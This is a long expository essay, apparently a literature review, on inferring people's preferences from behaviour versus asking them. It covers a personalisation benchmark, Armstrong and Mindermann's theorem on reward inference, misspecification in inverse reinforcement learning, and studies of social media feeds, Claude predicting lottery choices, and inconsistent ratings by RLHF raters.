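The method then checks the candidate against the rest of the user's history. Each explicit event that agrees with the candidate adds one point, each implicit event that agrees adds half a point, and contradictory events weaken the candidate. A long-term preference needs 20 points from explicit evidence (20 likes or saves) or 50 points from implicit evidence (100 lingering views). A short-term intent, such as planning a trip, needs only 3 points.

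These thresholds require far more evidence than the earlier flight calculation, in which two identical choices were enough for a probability of 0.86. The caution makes sense because events in a feed aren't independent. Once a feed starts showing someone videos about bread, she will linger on some of them, and each view will look like new evidence that she is interested in bread. But requiring 100 views in 30 days also favours daily habits over things that matter. A woman who reads carefully about her father's illness twice a week would never reach the threshold. Jiang and colleagues set the numbers by experiment on this dataset, so another platform would need to find its own.

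To protect privacy, the underlying dataset makes each test user a composite, with events drawn from the pooled histories of about ten people with similar interests. Jiang and colleagues then used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to write biographies, messages and chatbot conversations that fit those events.

### How well the models guess

Each test gives a model access to a user's history up to a certain moment from six apps, including Instagram, a chatbot and a calendar. Jiang and colleagues tried eight combinations of model and method, which scored between 47.7% and 53.7% overall. The best was Claude Opus 4.8 working as an agent that searches the files. The results for each task are more informative than the overall score, which combines very different tasks.

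| Task | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 16 posts by what the user will engage with next | 25.2% | 35.3% |
| Follow the user's written request for more or less of a topic | 72.6% | 77.5% |
| Answer after a preference has changed or expired | 56.9% | 79.7% |
| Answer without bringing up a sensitive event | 38.0% | 77.3% |
| Warn the user about a likely mistake | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| Stay silent when there is no reason to interrupt | 42.5% | 89.4% |

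Predicting the next engagement was hard for every model. Under the standard scoring formula, a model gets full marks for placing the right post first, about 39% for placing it fifth and nothing for placing it any lower. A random order would average about 18%, so the models did better than chance, but not by much. Pooling histories may explain part of the difficulty, because a test user's next event may come from a different person than the previous event.

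The models did much better when users said what they wanted, for example by asking the feed's AI for fewer posts on some topic. However, a named topic is an easier target than an unknown next click, so we can't tell from the gap how much of the improvement came from asking.

Warnings had the lowest scores in the table. In one example, the user's calendar shows a flight from JFK airport in New York, but she asks the chatbot about a train to Newark in New Jersey. An assistant with access to both apps could notice the problem. The two Claude agents were good at staying silent when they had no reason to interrupt, but also tended to stay silent when the user needed a warning, so some of their apparent restraint may have been passivity.

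I would not read the scores outside the feed tasks as direct measures of how well a model understands a person.

Language models graded most of those answers against users whose biographies and conversations GPT-5.5 had written. The scores therefore partly measure agreement with another model's portrayal of the user.

### Old, misplaced and shared preferences

Some preferences soon go out of date. Jiang and colleagues followed 1,554 sustained interests over the month and found that 13% faded and 8% were just emerging, while 77% kept gaining support. When a preference had expired, GPT-5.5 with Mem0 still relied on it in 51.4% of cases, compared with 25.7% for GPT-5.5 with a written summary. Retrieval by similarity makes this error more likely, because a note about planning a cruise will still closely match a question about holidays after the cruise is over.

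A system can instead prioritise recent behaviour. Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* reports that Phoenix bases its predictions on the last 128 posts a user engaged with. The average user sees 20 to 30 posts a day, so their 128 must cover at least four days and probably several weeks. A heavy user's 128 might cover one evening, and posts about a single football match could dominate the record.

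A preference can also be current but belong to another part of the user's life. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a hotel recommendation that mentions the user's past interest in facial surgery. Their tests included questions that a model should answer without revealing a sensitive event, such as a divorce or an illness. Gemini 3.5 Flash leaked private information in 36.6% of these cases when it read the full history, and in 6.5% when it worked from a written summary.

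Across three tests of restraint, the summary raised Gemini's score from under 60% to about 70% but lowered GPT-5.5's from about 75% to 71%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 treats whatever is in the summary as safe to use, while Gemini treats it more as background. A developer who switches models would therefore have to test the same memory again.

Shared accounts cause a different error, because the history is accurate but covers more than one person. Suppose a couple share a film account, and one watches horror while the other watches romances. In the Netflix Prize style of model, one of the account's numbers might run from −1 for romance to +1 for horror, and no value would give both genres a high score. A model with dozens of numbers can more easily fit both tastes, but it still doesn't identify which person is watching.

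Sharing a chatbot account can have worse results than a poor film recommendation. If one partner asks about a fertility clinic, the chatbot could bring up a saved memory of that conversation in an answer to the other.

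## Can behaviour alone settle what a person wants?

Feeds and chatbots often guess wrongly because their records are short, out of date or shared between two people. But even with a perfect record of what a person does now and what she would do in every situation she could face, a program could not work out what she wants unless someone supplied assumptions that her behaviour does not contain. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

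### Four explanations for the same lunch

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), where p is her planner and R is her reward function. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all her rationality, habits and biases. A pair fits the evidence if p(R) = π, where π is the policy the program has observed.

Take a woman who buys chips every lunchtime. At least four pairs produce this behaviour, and each calls for different help.

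| What she wants (R) | How she chooses (p) | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Picks what she wants most | Have the chips ready when she arrives |
| Anything but chips | Always picks what she wants least | Serve her something else |
| Nothing in particular | Repeats the same order regardless | Leave her lunch alone |
| Salad | Gives in to the smell of the fryer | Order the salad for her in advance |

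More observations would not tell these explanations apart, because the perfect record already includes them all and each explanation can accommodate it. Suppose the canteen took orders the evening before and the woman chose salad. A woman who wants salad might do this, while one who loves chips presumably wouldn't. But she might also enjoy ordering salad in the evening and eating chips at noon, hate doing both and choose them for that reason, or have two habits instead of one.

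Armstrong and Mindermann call their general proof trivial. We can pair any reward function, such as one under which a person wants only to stand in the rain, with a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy she actually follows. This pair fits every observation, so even perfect knowledge of her behaviour cannot rule out any reward function.

If a traveller avoids layovers in Frankfurt, a program can use more varied evidence, such as how he treats layovers in Zurich, to infer what he wants, but only if it assumes that he avoids what he dislikes. If that assumption is in doubt, observing him in more airports cannot confirm it.

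The program can't avoid the problem by choosing a cautious policy either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one for a given reward function. Whatever policy the program adopts, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Her behaviour rules out no reward function, so that one might be hers. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this with David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

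### Why simplicity does not pick the sensible explanation

Most people would dismiss the theory that the woman hates chips but always buys them, because it seems needlessly odd. When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Their second, less obvious result is that even with this rule, we can't infer what a person wants from behaviour alone.

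Any pair that fits the evidence already contains the woman's policy, because applying the planner to the reward function reproduces it. So no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Armstrong and Mindermann then construct three pairs that add almost nothing to it:

- a reward function that gives one point to whatever she does and zero to everything else, with a planner that takes the highest-scoring action
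- the same reward function with its sign reversed, with a planner that takes the lowest-scoring action
- a reward function that is zero everywhere, with a planner that ignores it and outputs her policy

They call these pairs degenerate. Each restates what she does without explaining it and is only a few lines of code longer than the policy.

Reversing the sign also works on a sensible explanation. Suppose she wants salad but gives in to the smell of the fryer. We can reverse the sign of every number in her reward function, so that she wants to avoid salad, and give her a planner that reverses the signs again before doing exactly what the original planner did. Her behaviour is unchanged, and the new explanation is only two minus signs longer. A program that chose between the two explanations by simplicity would have almost no basis for inferring that she wants salad rather than wants to avoid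 it.

These claims are only partly formal. The length of a description depends on the programming language. Switching between two languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but that amount depends on the languages and can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that one could design a language in which the sensible pair is written "0" and every other pair is enormously long. Their result therefore assumes a "reasonable" language, one that can express steps such as negation in short programs, but nobody has settled what counts as reasonable. The assumption looks fair, since anyone designing a language to favour the sensible pair would already need to know which pair that is.

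They only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue partly that a sensible planner has to specify the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. As weaker evidence, they note that people have looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one. But the sign reversal doesn't depend on this conjecture. Even if the sensible pair were the simplest of all, its mirror image would be almost as simple.

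Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If running time is counted as well as length, degenerate pairs still rank among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes the three pairs above, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that other degenerate pairs could divide the complexity in whatever proportion the rule specifies.

### The assumptions people share

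Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people infer each other's wants all the time and often agree, but they argue that their theorem applies to people too. If observation cannot settle what someone wants, people who agree about it must share premises that they did not learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these premises normative assumptions, and they include beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For instance, the viewers who judged where a dot in a maze was heading had to assume that it was taking a reasonable route to somewhere it wanted to be.

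*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives everyday examples of assumptions used to infer what people want. One is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry with you, and that this is not a good thing. Some assumptions settle conflicts between wants, such as the view that moral values matter more than tastes. Programmers can add assumptions like these without noticing, when they label data or correct what look like obvious errors. For example, an engineer who deletes an order for forty toasters as a mistake may be assuming that nobody could want that many. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that learning what people value has to be "at least semi-supervised", meaning that people must supply some of the judgements along with the raw behaviour. They think writing out all the assumptions by hand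 would be prohibitively complex.

A widely shared assumption can be wrong, and some assumptions are shared only locally. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 study in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a choice puzzle, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers. Whether a canteen assistant records the woman's order as a mistake or a preference would depend on whether its engineers regard chips as a lapse or as lunch.

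One proposal instead derives the planner from biology, by assuming that people make the best use of limited mental effort. Many biases then become sensible shortcuts in the environments where people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann think this could help in theory but would be extremely difficult. They also reject an assumption it would rely on, that people's goals are roughly what evolution optimises for.

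Evidence from inside a person's head could also narrow the possibilities. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. She may want to win the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. She calls his bet. If she wants the money, she has judged from the cards that she will probably win. If she wants to flatter Bob, she has judged from his confident manner that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Her action is the same in both cases, but someone who could read the procedure she followed could tell which estimate she used. They would still have to work out which part of the procedure represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner, because nothing in the brain labels those parts.

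### Building known mistakes into the planner

A designer who accepts that assumptions are needed can start with mistakes that psychologists have documented. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman that uses Bayesian inference to estimate a person's preferences and specific biases together. One of these biases is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses much of its value over the first short delay and less over later ones. A common formula divides the reward's value by 1 + k × delay, where k measures impatience.

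Suppose chips are worth 6 points to the woman as she eats them, salad is worth 10 points the next day, when she feels better for it, and k = 1 per day. At the counter, chips score 6 and salad scores 10/2 = 5, so she buys chips. A day earlier, chips score 6/2 = 3 and salad scores 10/3, or about 3.3, so she would order salad. A program that allows for this bias can explain both choices with one stable reward function in which salad is worth more, whereas a program that assumes only random errors might infer from her mixed choices that she hardly cares which she eats.

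The theorem still applies to the bias model, because her behaviour also fits another pair, in which her tastes really change between evening and noon. The designer ruled out that pair by assuming that her wants stay the same and that her impatience is a mistake.

Listing every bias by hand would take a long time, so in 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn biases from people's behaviour across similar tasks. They found this difficult without prior knowledge, according to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022). *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports that the method had very limited benefit over assuming noisy rationality, which Shah's team attributed to the brittleness of their deep-learning model.

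Chan and colleagues wanted to know how much a correct model of a bias would help. They used simulated people because they could not have independently known the true reward function of real ones. Checking the program's inferences against what real people said they wanted would have required an assumption about how people report their wants.

In one study, researchers created 20 small random worlds, each with 64 possible reward functions, and altered the simulated people's planning to make them short-sighted, optimistic or averse to losses, among other biases. They compared a program that knew the bias with one that treated every departure from the best action as noise. The second program could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial probabilities for the reward functions.

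On a simple grid, for example, a short-sighted person might walk to a small reward nearby because she doesn't plan far enough ahead to take account of a larger, more distant one. A program that assumes noisy rationality infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much to her as the distant one. If she does this every day, the program becomes more confident in the error.

When the program knew the bias, however, some biased people revealed more about their wants than perfectly rational people did. In another version of the grid, the distant reward is worth 4 and the nearby one is worth either 0 or 1. A rational person heads for the distant reward in both cases, so her route doesn't show what the nearby one is worth. Someone who plans only five steps ahead goes to the nearby reward only if it is worth 1, so her route shows its value.

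Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much alike under all four. For these drivers, the program's score was no better than guessing, equivalent to giving the true reward function a probability of 25%. For drivers who planned three steps ahead, the score was equivalent to a probability of about 50%.

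These gains depend on an accurate model of the bias, but a rough model often still worked better than treating the person's mistakes as random noise. This was true in many of the simulations when the program assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, or even the wrong kind of short-sightedness. Real people are harder to model because they combine several biases, including, as Chan and colleagues point out, some that nobody has discovered yet.

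### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Every model of a person contains some errors, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in what is inferred. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how far behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inference fails. They found that if the program knows the person's behaviour fully, using the wrong β (the number for how reliably she chooses the best option) does no harm, because it rescales all her inferred rewards and leaves her ranking of policies unchanged.

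*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. If the program is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, the standard models cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, which is about the distance between two unrelated reward functions.

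Suppose the program assumes that a person counts tomorrow at 90% of today, and her choices show that chips beat salad by one point. Chips might give her 1 point of pleasure and no after-effects. They might also give her 91 points of pleasure today and 100 points of discomfort tomorrow, because 91 − 0.90 × 100 = 1. Both reward functions fit her choices, so the program cannot tell which is right. But if she really counts tomorrow at 95%, the second reward function scores chips at 91 − 95 = −4, which makes salad the better choice. Larger numbers can make the reversal arbitrarily strong, however close the assumed rate is to the real one.

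A designer could exclude reward functions with huge values that almost cancel out. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the candidates might avoid some of these failures, but the limit must not exclude the person's true reward function. That function may itself have large values that almost cancel out, as when someone with a stomach condition gets great pleasure from chips and great pain afterwards.

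Errors about what a person's actions lead to can be just as serious. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, two reward functions are identical on a slippery grid, where each step may veer to either side, but on a grid with firm footing, one rewards going right and the other rewards going left. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a finding by Rachel Freedman and colleagues that a mistake about which options the person had can also be catastrophic. If the salad has always sold out by the time the woman reaches the counter, her choice of chips is no evidence that she prefers them to salad.

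Hong and colleagues are more optimistic. They too prove that a tiny error in the model can produce a large error in the inferred reward, but their proof relies on a person whose behaviour is distorted at exactly the actions the program happened to observe. They consider this unlikely in practice. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, they show that

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

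where c measures how sharply the behaviour favours one reward function over its neighbours. Roughly, the condition requires that making chocolate more valuable to someone who already prefers it never makes her switch to vanilla. It sounds harmless, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates it.

They also tested the idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player guides a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. A program inferred the pad's position from how they flew. Its estimate improved steadily as its model of the players became more accurate, and there was no sign that small errors in the model caused disastrous errors in the estimate.

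The two teams disagree partly because they apply different standards. Skalse and Abate want a guarantee that covers every candidate reward function, so one bad case would disprove it. Hong and colleagues measure the average error and assume that one reward function fits the data best. They could also check their answer in Lunar Lander, because the experimenters had set the goal as a single number. Their result is good evidence that better models of people help with well-defined tasks, but much weaker evidence that they help infer everyday preferences, such as what someone wants for lunch.

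### What designers can do with stated assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann's first result holds even when the program knows the person's behaviour perfectly, so more data or computing power cannot overcome it. But it applies only to a program that assumes nothing about the planner. If a designer supplies an assumption, the inference can work well, and its quality depends on how close the assumption is to the truth.

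Behaviour alone may not reveal that a designer's assumption about how a person chooses is false, because a wrong model can still fit the behaviour well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the maximum-entropy model, a close relative of noisy rationality, can explain any policy that gives every action some chance of being chosen. If the person didn't choose the way the model assumes, the calculation still produces a definite reward function, but it may not be hers.

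*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies a case where an error does limited damage. The demonstrator behaves as if she had a reward function close to her true one, perhaps because she is slightly mistaken about the task. The program inherits her mistake, but does about as well in new environments as she would have done herself. This result applies to someone who slightly overestimates how much she likes chips, but not to someone who does the opposite of what she wants.

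Other researchers replace one assumption with a more plausible one. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier work on modelling people's mistakes assumed that their behaviour stays fixed over time, and instead studies people who are still learning. For example, a new employee may buy chips for a week only because she hasn't found the salad bar.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) allows for a person demonstrating one part of a task carefully and neglecting another. Someone showing a robot how to carry a cup might concentrate on keeping it level and forget to keep it away from a laptop. The method gives each feature of the task its own reliability number, then asks for further demonstrations that focus on the neglected features. Its designers chose the high and low values of that number using simulated human feedback, so the method still assumes something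 about how carefully people attend when asked.

A simple assumption that people act rationally can work well in route planning. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system that learned from 110 million Google Maps trips how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%, and Rawat and Rust believe it is the largest published real-world use of inverse reinforcement learning. The assumption is plausible here because most travellers want to reach their destination without much trouble. Even so, the program can't distinguish a driver who has never noticed a quicker road from one who dislikes it.

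## Is it better to watch what people do or to ask them?

If a route planner cannot tell whether a driver dislikes a quicker road or has never noticed it, it could ask her. Economists have tended to distrust people's answers, which often predict behaviour badly and may reflect what people think the questioner wants to hear. Many researchers who study social media distrust behaviour instead, because people spend hours on posts that they say they would rather not see. Both sides can cite good experiments. The results differ partly because the settings differed, and partly because the researchers disagreed about what counts as a correct guess about what someone wants.

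### Predicting choices between gambles

The economists Keaton Ellis and Wanying Huang compared the two approaches directly in *Should I State or Should I Show?*. Between February and April 2026, 267 American adults each made 13 choices between two lotteries. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices on their behalf. They could look back at their choices as they wrote, and they had good reason to write useful instructions because the agent's decisions could determine their bonus. Finally, they chose one lottery from each of 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would grade the AI against these choices.

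Ellis and Huang used two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to predict each person's new choices. One copy was given the 13 earlier choices, and the other was given the instructions. Further versions received either less information or instructions that Claude had written itself.

| What the agent knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
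| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Out of 13 new choices, the agent that saw the person's earlier choices got about 9.6 right on average (74%), compared with 9.2 for the agent that read the person's instructions and 8.5 for the agent that knew nothing. The practical difference is small, but seeing the choices raised accuracy by nine percentage points over knowing nothing, while reading the instructions raised it by only six. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, scored 75%, so Claude learned about as much from them as an established method does.

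Two choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from the harder questions or from questions that test for departures from standard theory. Easy questions were less useful because almost everybody picks a lottery that is plainly better, so the answer reveals little about the person.

Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap between Claude's instructions and people's own to how they were written. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters and people's own 239. People used words such as "highest" and "chance" far more often, while Claude wrote more about "expected" and "value". Written instructions can therefore convey nearly all the information in people's choices. But Claude wrote its instructions by summarising behaviour, so their success doesn't show that asking people works. The result also depends on the writer, since GPT-5.4's instructions for the same job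 did no better than people's own.

Some people's preferences are harder to put into words than others'. Suppose someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40. If both probabilities are divided by four, she must choose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, she should still choose the $30, but many people switch. The experiment looked for up to four reversals of this general sort, which economists associate with Maurice Allais. Among people who showed none, the agent that read instructions and the agent that saw choices did about equally well. Each reversal lowered the first agent's accuracy by 4.1 percentage points, but the second's by only 2.6. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who show these reversals have more complicated preferences, which they can express by choosing without having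 to describe them.

People were poor judges of which agent predicted them better. The agent given their choices did better for 46% of participants, the agent given their instructions did better for 28%, and the rest were ties. Everyone had also picked one of the two agents to act for them. Among participants for whom one agent was better, 56% had picked it, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance. Most people had picked the agent they expected to do better, but their expectations were often wrong. Letting users decide whether an assistant should learn from their history or follow their instructions may therefore do little to improve its guesses.

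The test favours behaviour in one respect, because it graded both agents on predicting what people chose next. One agent could use earlier choices of the same kind, while the other had to work from a description. This seems a fair standard for gambles, since few people pick a lottery against their better judgement. Ellis and Huang leave open what happens when people's words and choices conflict, for example through present bias (giving too much weight to immediate rewards) or social desirability bias (giving the answer that sounds best). As they point out, the person's true preferences may then be unclear, and an experimenter would have no agreed standard for grading the agents.

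### Asking people about their own feeds

Present bias is much more likely in a social media feed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent posts from the accounts they followed. Participants read them all in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

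The most recent posts provide a baseline because people choose whom to follow. Someone who follows angry people will see angry posts in both the ranked feed and the feed of recent posts, so only the difference between the two is due to the ranking.

The ranked posts were angrier and more partisan than the chronological ones. Milli and colleagues measured the differences in standard deviations, relative to how much posts in the chronological feed varied. Anger was 0.47 higher, and partisanship and hostility between political camps were each 0.24 higher. Readers also felt somewhat worse about the opposing side after reading ranked posts (by 0.17). Overall, they wanted the ranked posts very slightly more than the chronological ones (by 0.06), but they wanted the ranked political posts less (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the service when it ranks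 their feed, so the ranking increased use while selecting political posts that people said they wanted less.

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a new feed. A post scored 1 if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't want more. The feed showed the ten highest-scoring posts, with ties broken at random. These posts were less angry and less partisan than the ones Twitter's ranking chose, and readers felt happier after reading them. But almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from leaving out posts from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side, so readers were partly asking to hear less from people they disagree with. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before.

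When the researchers broke ties by preferring posts without hostility, hostility fell much further and the feed no longer favoured the reader's own side. This fix is promising, but it adds a goal chosen by the designers to those that users stated. The pool of posts was also small, and Twitter had selected about half of them for engagement, so readers may have found few civil posts from the other side.

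The study collected data at a single point in time, so it can't show whether the effects last. Its participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues cite a separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which found that ranking had no significant effect on how people felt about the other party over periods of up to three months.

A newer audit suggests that some kinds of behaviour mislead much more than others. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, collected feeds from 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. A language model labelled each post with whichever of 19 basic values it expressed, such as caring or tradition, and the researchers compared these with the values each user reported holding. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two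 rankings of values matched exactly, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other. The correlation was 0.30 for posts from the accounts people followed, but −0.15 for the values that X's ranking promoted when it selected from those posts.

People's likes and reposts matched their stated values fairly well, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.41 among Democrats and Republicans. Their replies showed almost no match, with correlations of 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. People often reply to argue, yet Epstein and colleagues note that X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The evidence on replies is thin, since they made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement and the engagement data came from 149 people. If the pattern holds, a platform could get closer to what its users say they value, without asking them, by giving likes more weight and replies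 less.

### Changing the question

People also give different answers about the same article depending on how a researcher asks. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes what people actually want to read from what they would ideally want to read. In the study, 898 people answered questions about both for 52 social media posts of news articles, and indicated how inclined they were to read each article now or save it for later. The researchers then trained models to predict people's answers about some articles from their reactions to the others.

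They then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new participants, chosen by one of the two models or at random. The model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend tips on personal finance, for instance, while the model of actual preferences was more likely to recommend an exposé of a paternity scandal.

The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models' recommendations differed. Of those who got the "actual" recommendation, 52% clicked to read it, compared with 40% for the "ideal" one. They also enjoyed it more (4.02 against 3.52 on a seven-point scale). But people who got the ideal recommendation felt better off (3.91 against 3.20) and were more inclined to think their time well spent (4.26 against 3.87). They also said they would pay more for the service, and were slightly more likely to want to use it again. Everyone had to read the recommended article whether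 or not they had clicked on it, so the ratings include people whom the headline didn't attract.

Both models in the experiment learned to predict answers to a question from people's reactions to other posts, and only the question differed, so the experiment did not really compare watching with asking. This is encouraging for a company that can survey only a few of its users, because it can use everyone's behaviour to predict how the rest would have answered. Feeds already use some predicted survey answers, but Milli and colleagues note that survey answers are harder to predict than engagement because platforms collect so few of them.

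The benefits that Khambatta and colleagues found are themselves self-reports, given right after people read one article. Someone who has just read about household budgeting may feel she ought to be better off, but nobody checked whether she saved any money.

In a small study, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight posts and react as they normally would. The participants then divided ten coins among eight other posts, according to how much they wanted similar content in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources than to low-quality ones, but did not engage significantly more with the high-quality sources. The researchers then interviewed 20 people who had engaged with low-quality news in the mock feed but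 given it one coin or none. They turned away four people who showed no such gap, so the interviews help to explain the gap but cannot show how common it is.

Each interviewee picked an imagined user (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative) and arranged a feed for that person from 15 posts. These feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than random orderings did. Interviewees put trustworthy sources near the top, and their feeds had about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement ranking. By contrast, the feed that Milli's team built from people's answers had shown those people less content from the other political side.

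The tasks may explain the difference. Milli's participants judged one post at a time for themselves, while Kim and colleagues' interviewees designed a whole feed for an imagined user and explained their reasons aloud to a researcher. Designing for imagined users was meant to reduce the pressure to look good, but people may still choose a more balanced feed for others than they would for themselves.

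### Answers with no preference behind them

People who rate chatbot answers for RLHF often face questions they have never considered, whereas someone who rates posts from her own feed can draw on years of reading similar ones. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the chatbot ratings do not record preferences at all. The paper starts from a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who asked the same people the same political questions at different times and found that on several issues their answers were only weakly related. Many people apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

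In other cases people do form a judgement, but they form it on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people make different choices about a treatment depending on whether they are told its 90% survival rate or its 10% death rate. Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four categories and propose a different way to handle each.

| Category | What produced the rating | Example of one person's ratings, out of 100 | Proposed treatment |
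|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference | A chatbot's reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot, which shifts with context | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A fault in the task or in how the person read it | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
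| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a settled one | A chatbot's agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | Use it for training and allow for real disagreement |

Ghafouri and colleagues propose telling the categories apart by checking whether a person's answers are consistent. They would check whether she gives similar ratings to the same item at different times, to the same request in different words, and to the same options in a different order, and whether her answers to related questions fit together. A large change in her ratings of an identical item suggests a non-attitude, especially if the item is as bland as a greeting. If her rating changes when the wording does, that suggests a constructed preference.

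Even together, these tests miss some problems. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, each rater's answers will look consistent. A developer might conclude that the raters have different tastes and personalise the chatbot for each, when they actually disagreed because the question was vague.

Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether people's ratings stay consistent over time and across wordings in two public datasets: PRISM, which contains ratings of chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a request is. When the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 for harm and a reworded version at 0. Carelessness probably doesn't fully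 explain the inconsistencies, because people who had passed attention checks also showed them.

In 44 of the conflicts in PRISM, the request and the answer were identical both times. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine preference. They had selected these cases because the scores conflicted, so the figures do not mean that most ratings are non-attitudes.

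Purely random answers would do limited damage. Suppose that 90% of the raters who have a view prefer answer A to answer B. If one rater in five has no view and picks at random, A's overall share falls to 82%, and under the Bradley–Terry formula the gap between the reward model's scores for A and B falls from about 2.2 to 1.5. With enough raters, the model still scores A higher.

In PluriHarms, however, the more inconsistent half of the raters also rated requests about 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of the requests. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not correct errors that tend in the same direction.

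It is less clear which verdicts were right. A person who scores nearly every request close to 100 has little room to contradict herself, so some of the apparent consistency may come from severity. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. They also accept that someone who prefers A to B three times out of four may have a weak preference worth learning from, and they object to treating her like someone who has no preference.

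Thinking harder doesn't necessarily make people more consistent. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and how much they used to drink. The 404 people in the analysis completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons within about two weeks. Six comparisons came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that participants wouldn't recognise them.

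On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison between two patients about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They changed it more often when the patients' advantages were closely balanced. People who took longer to decide were, if anything, slightly less consistent, so haste is unlikely to explain the changes.

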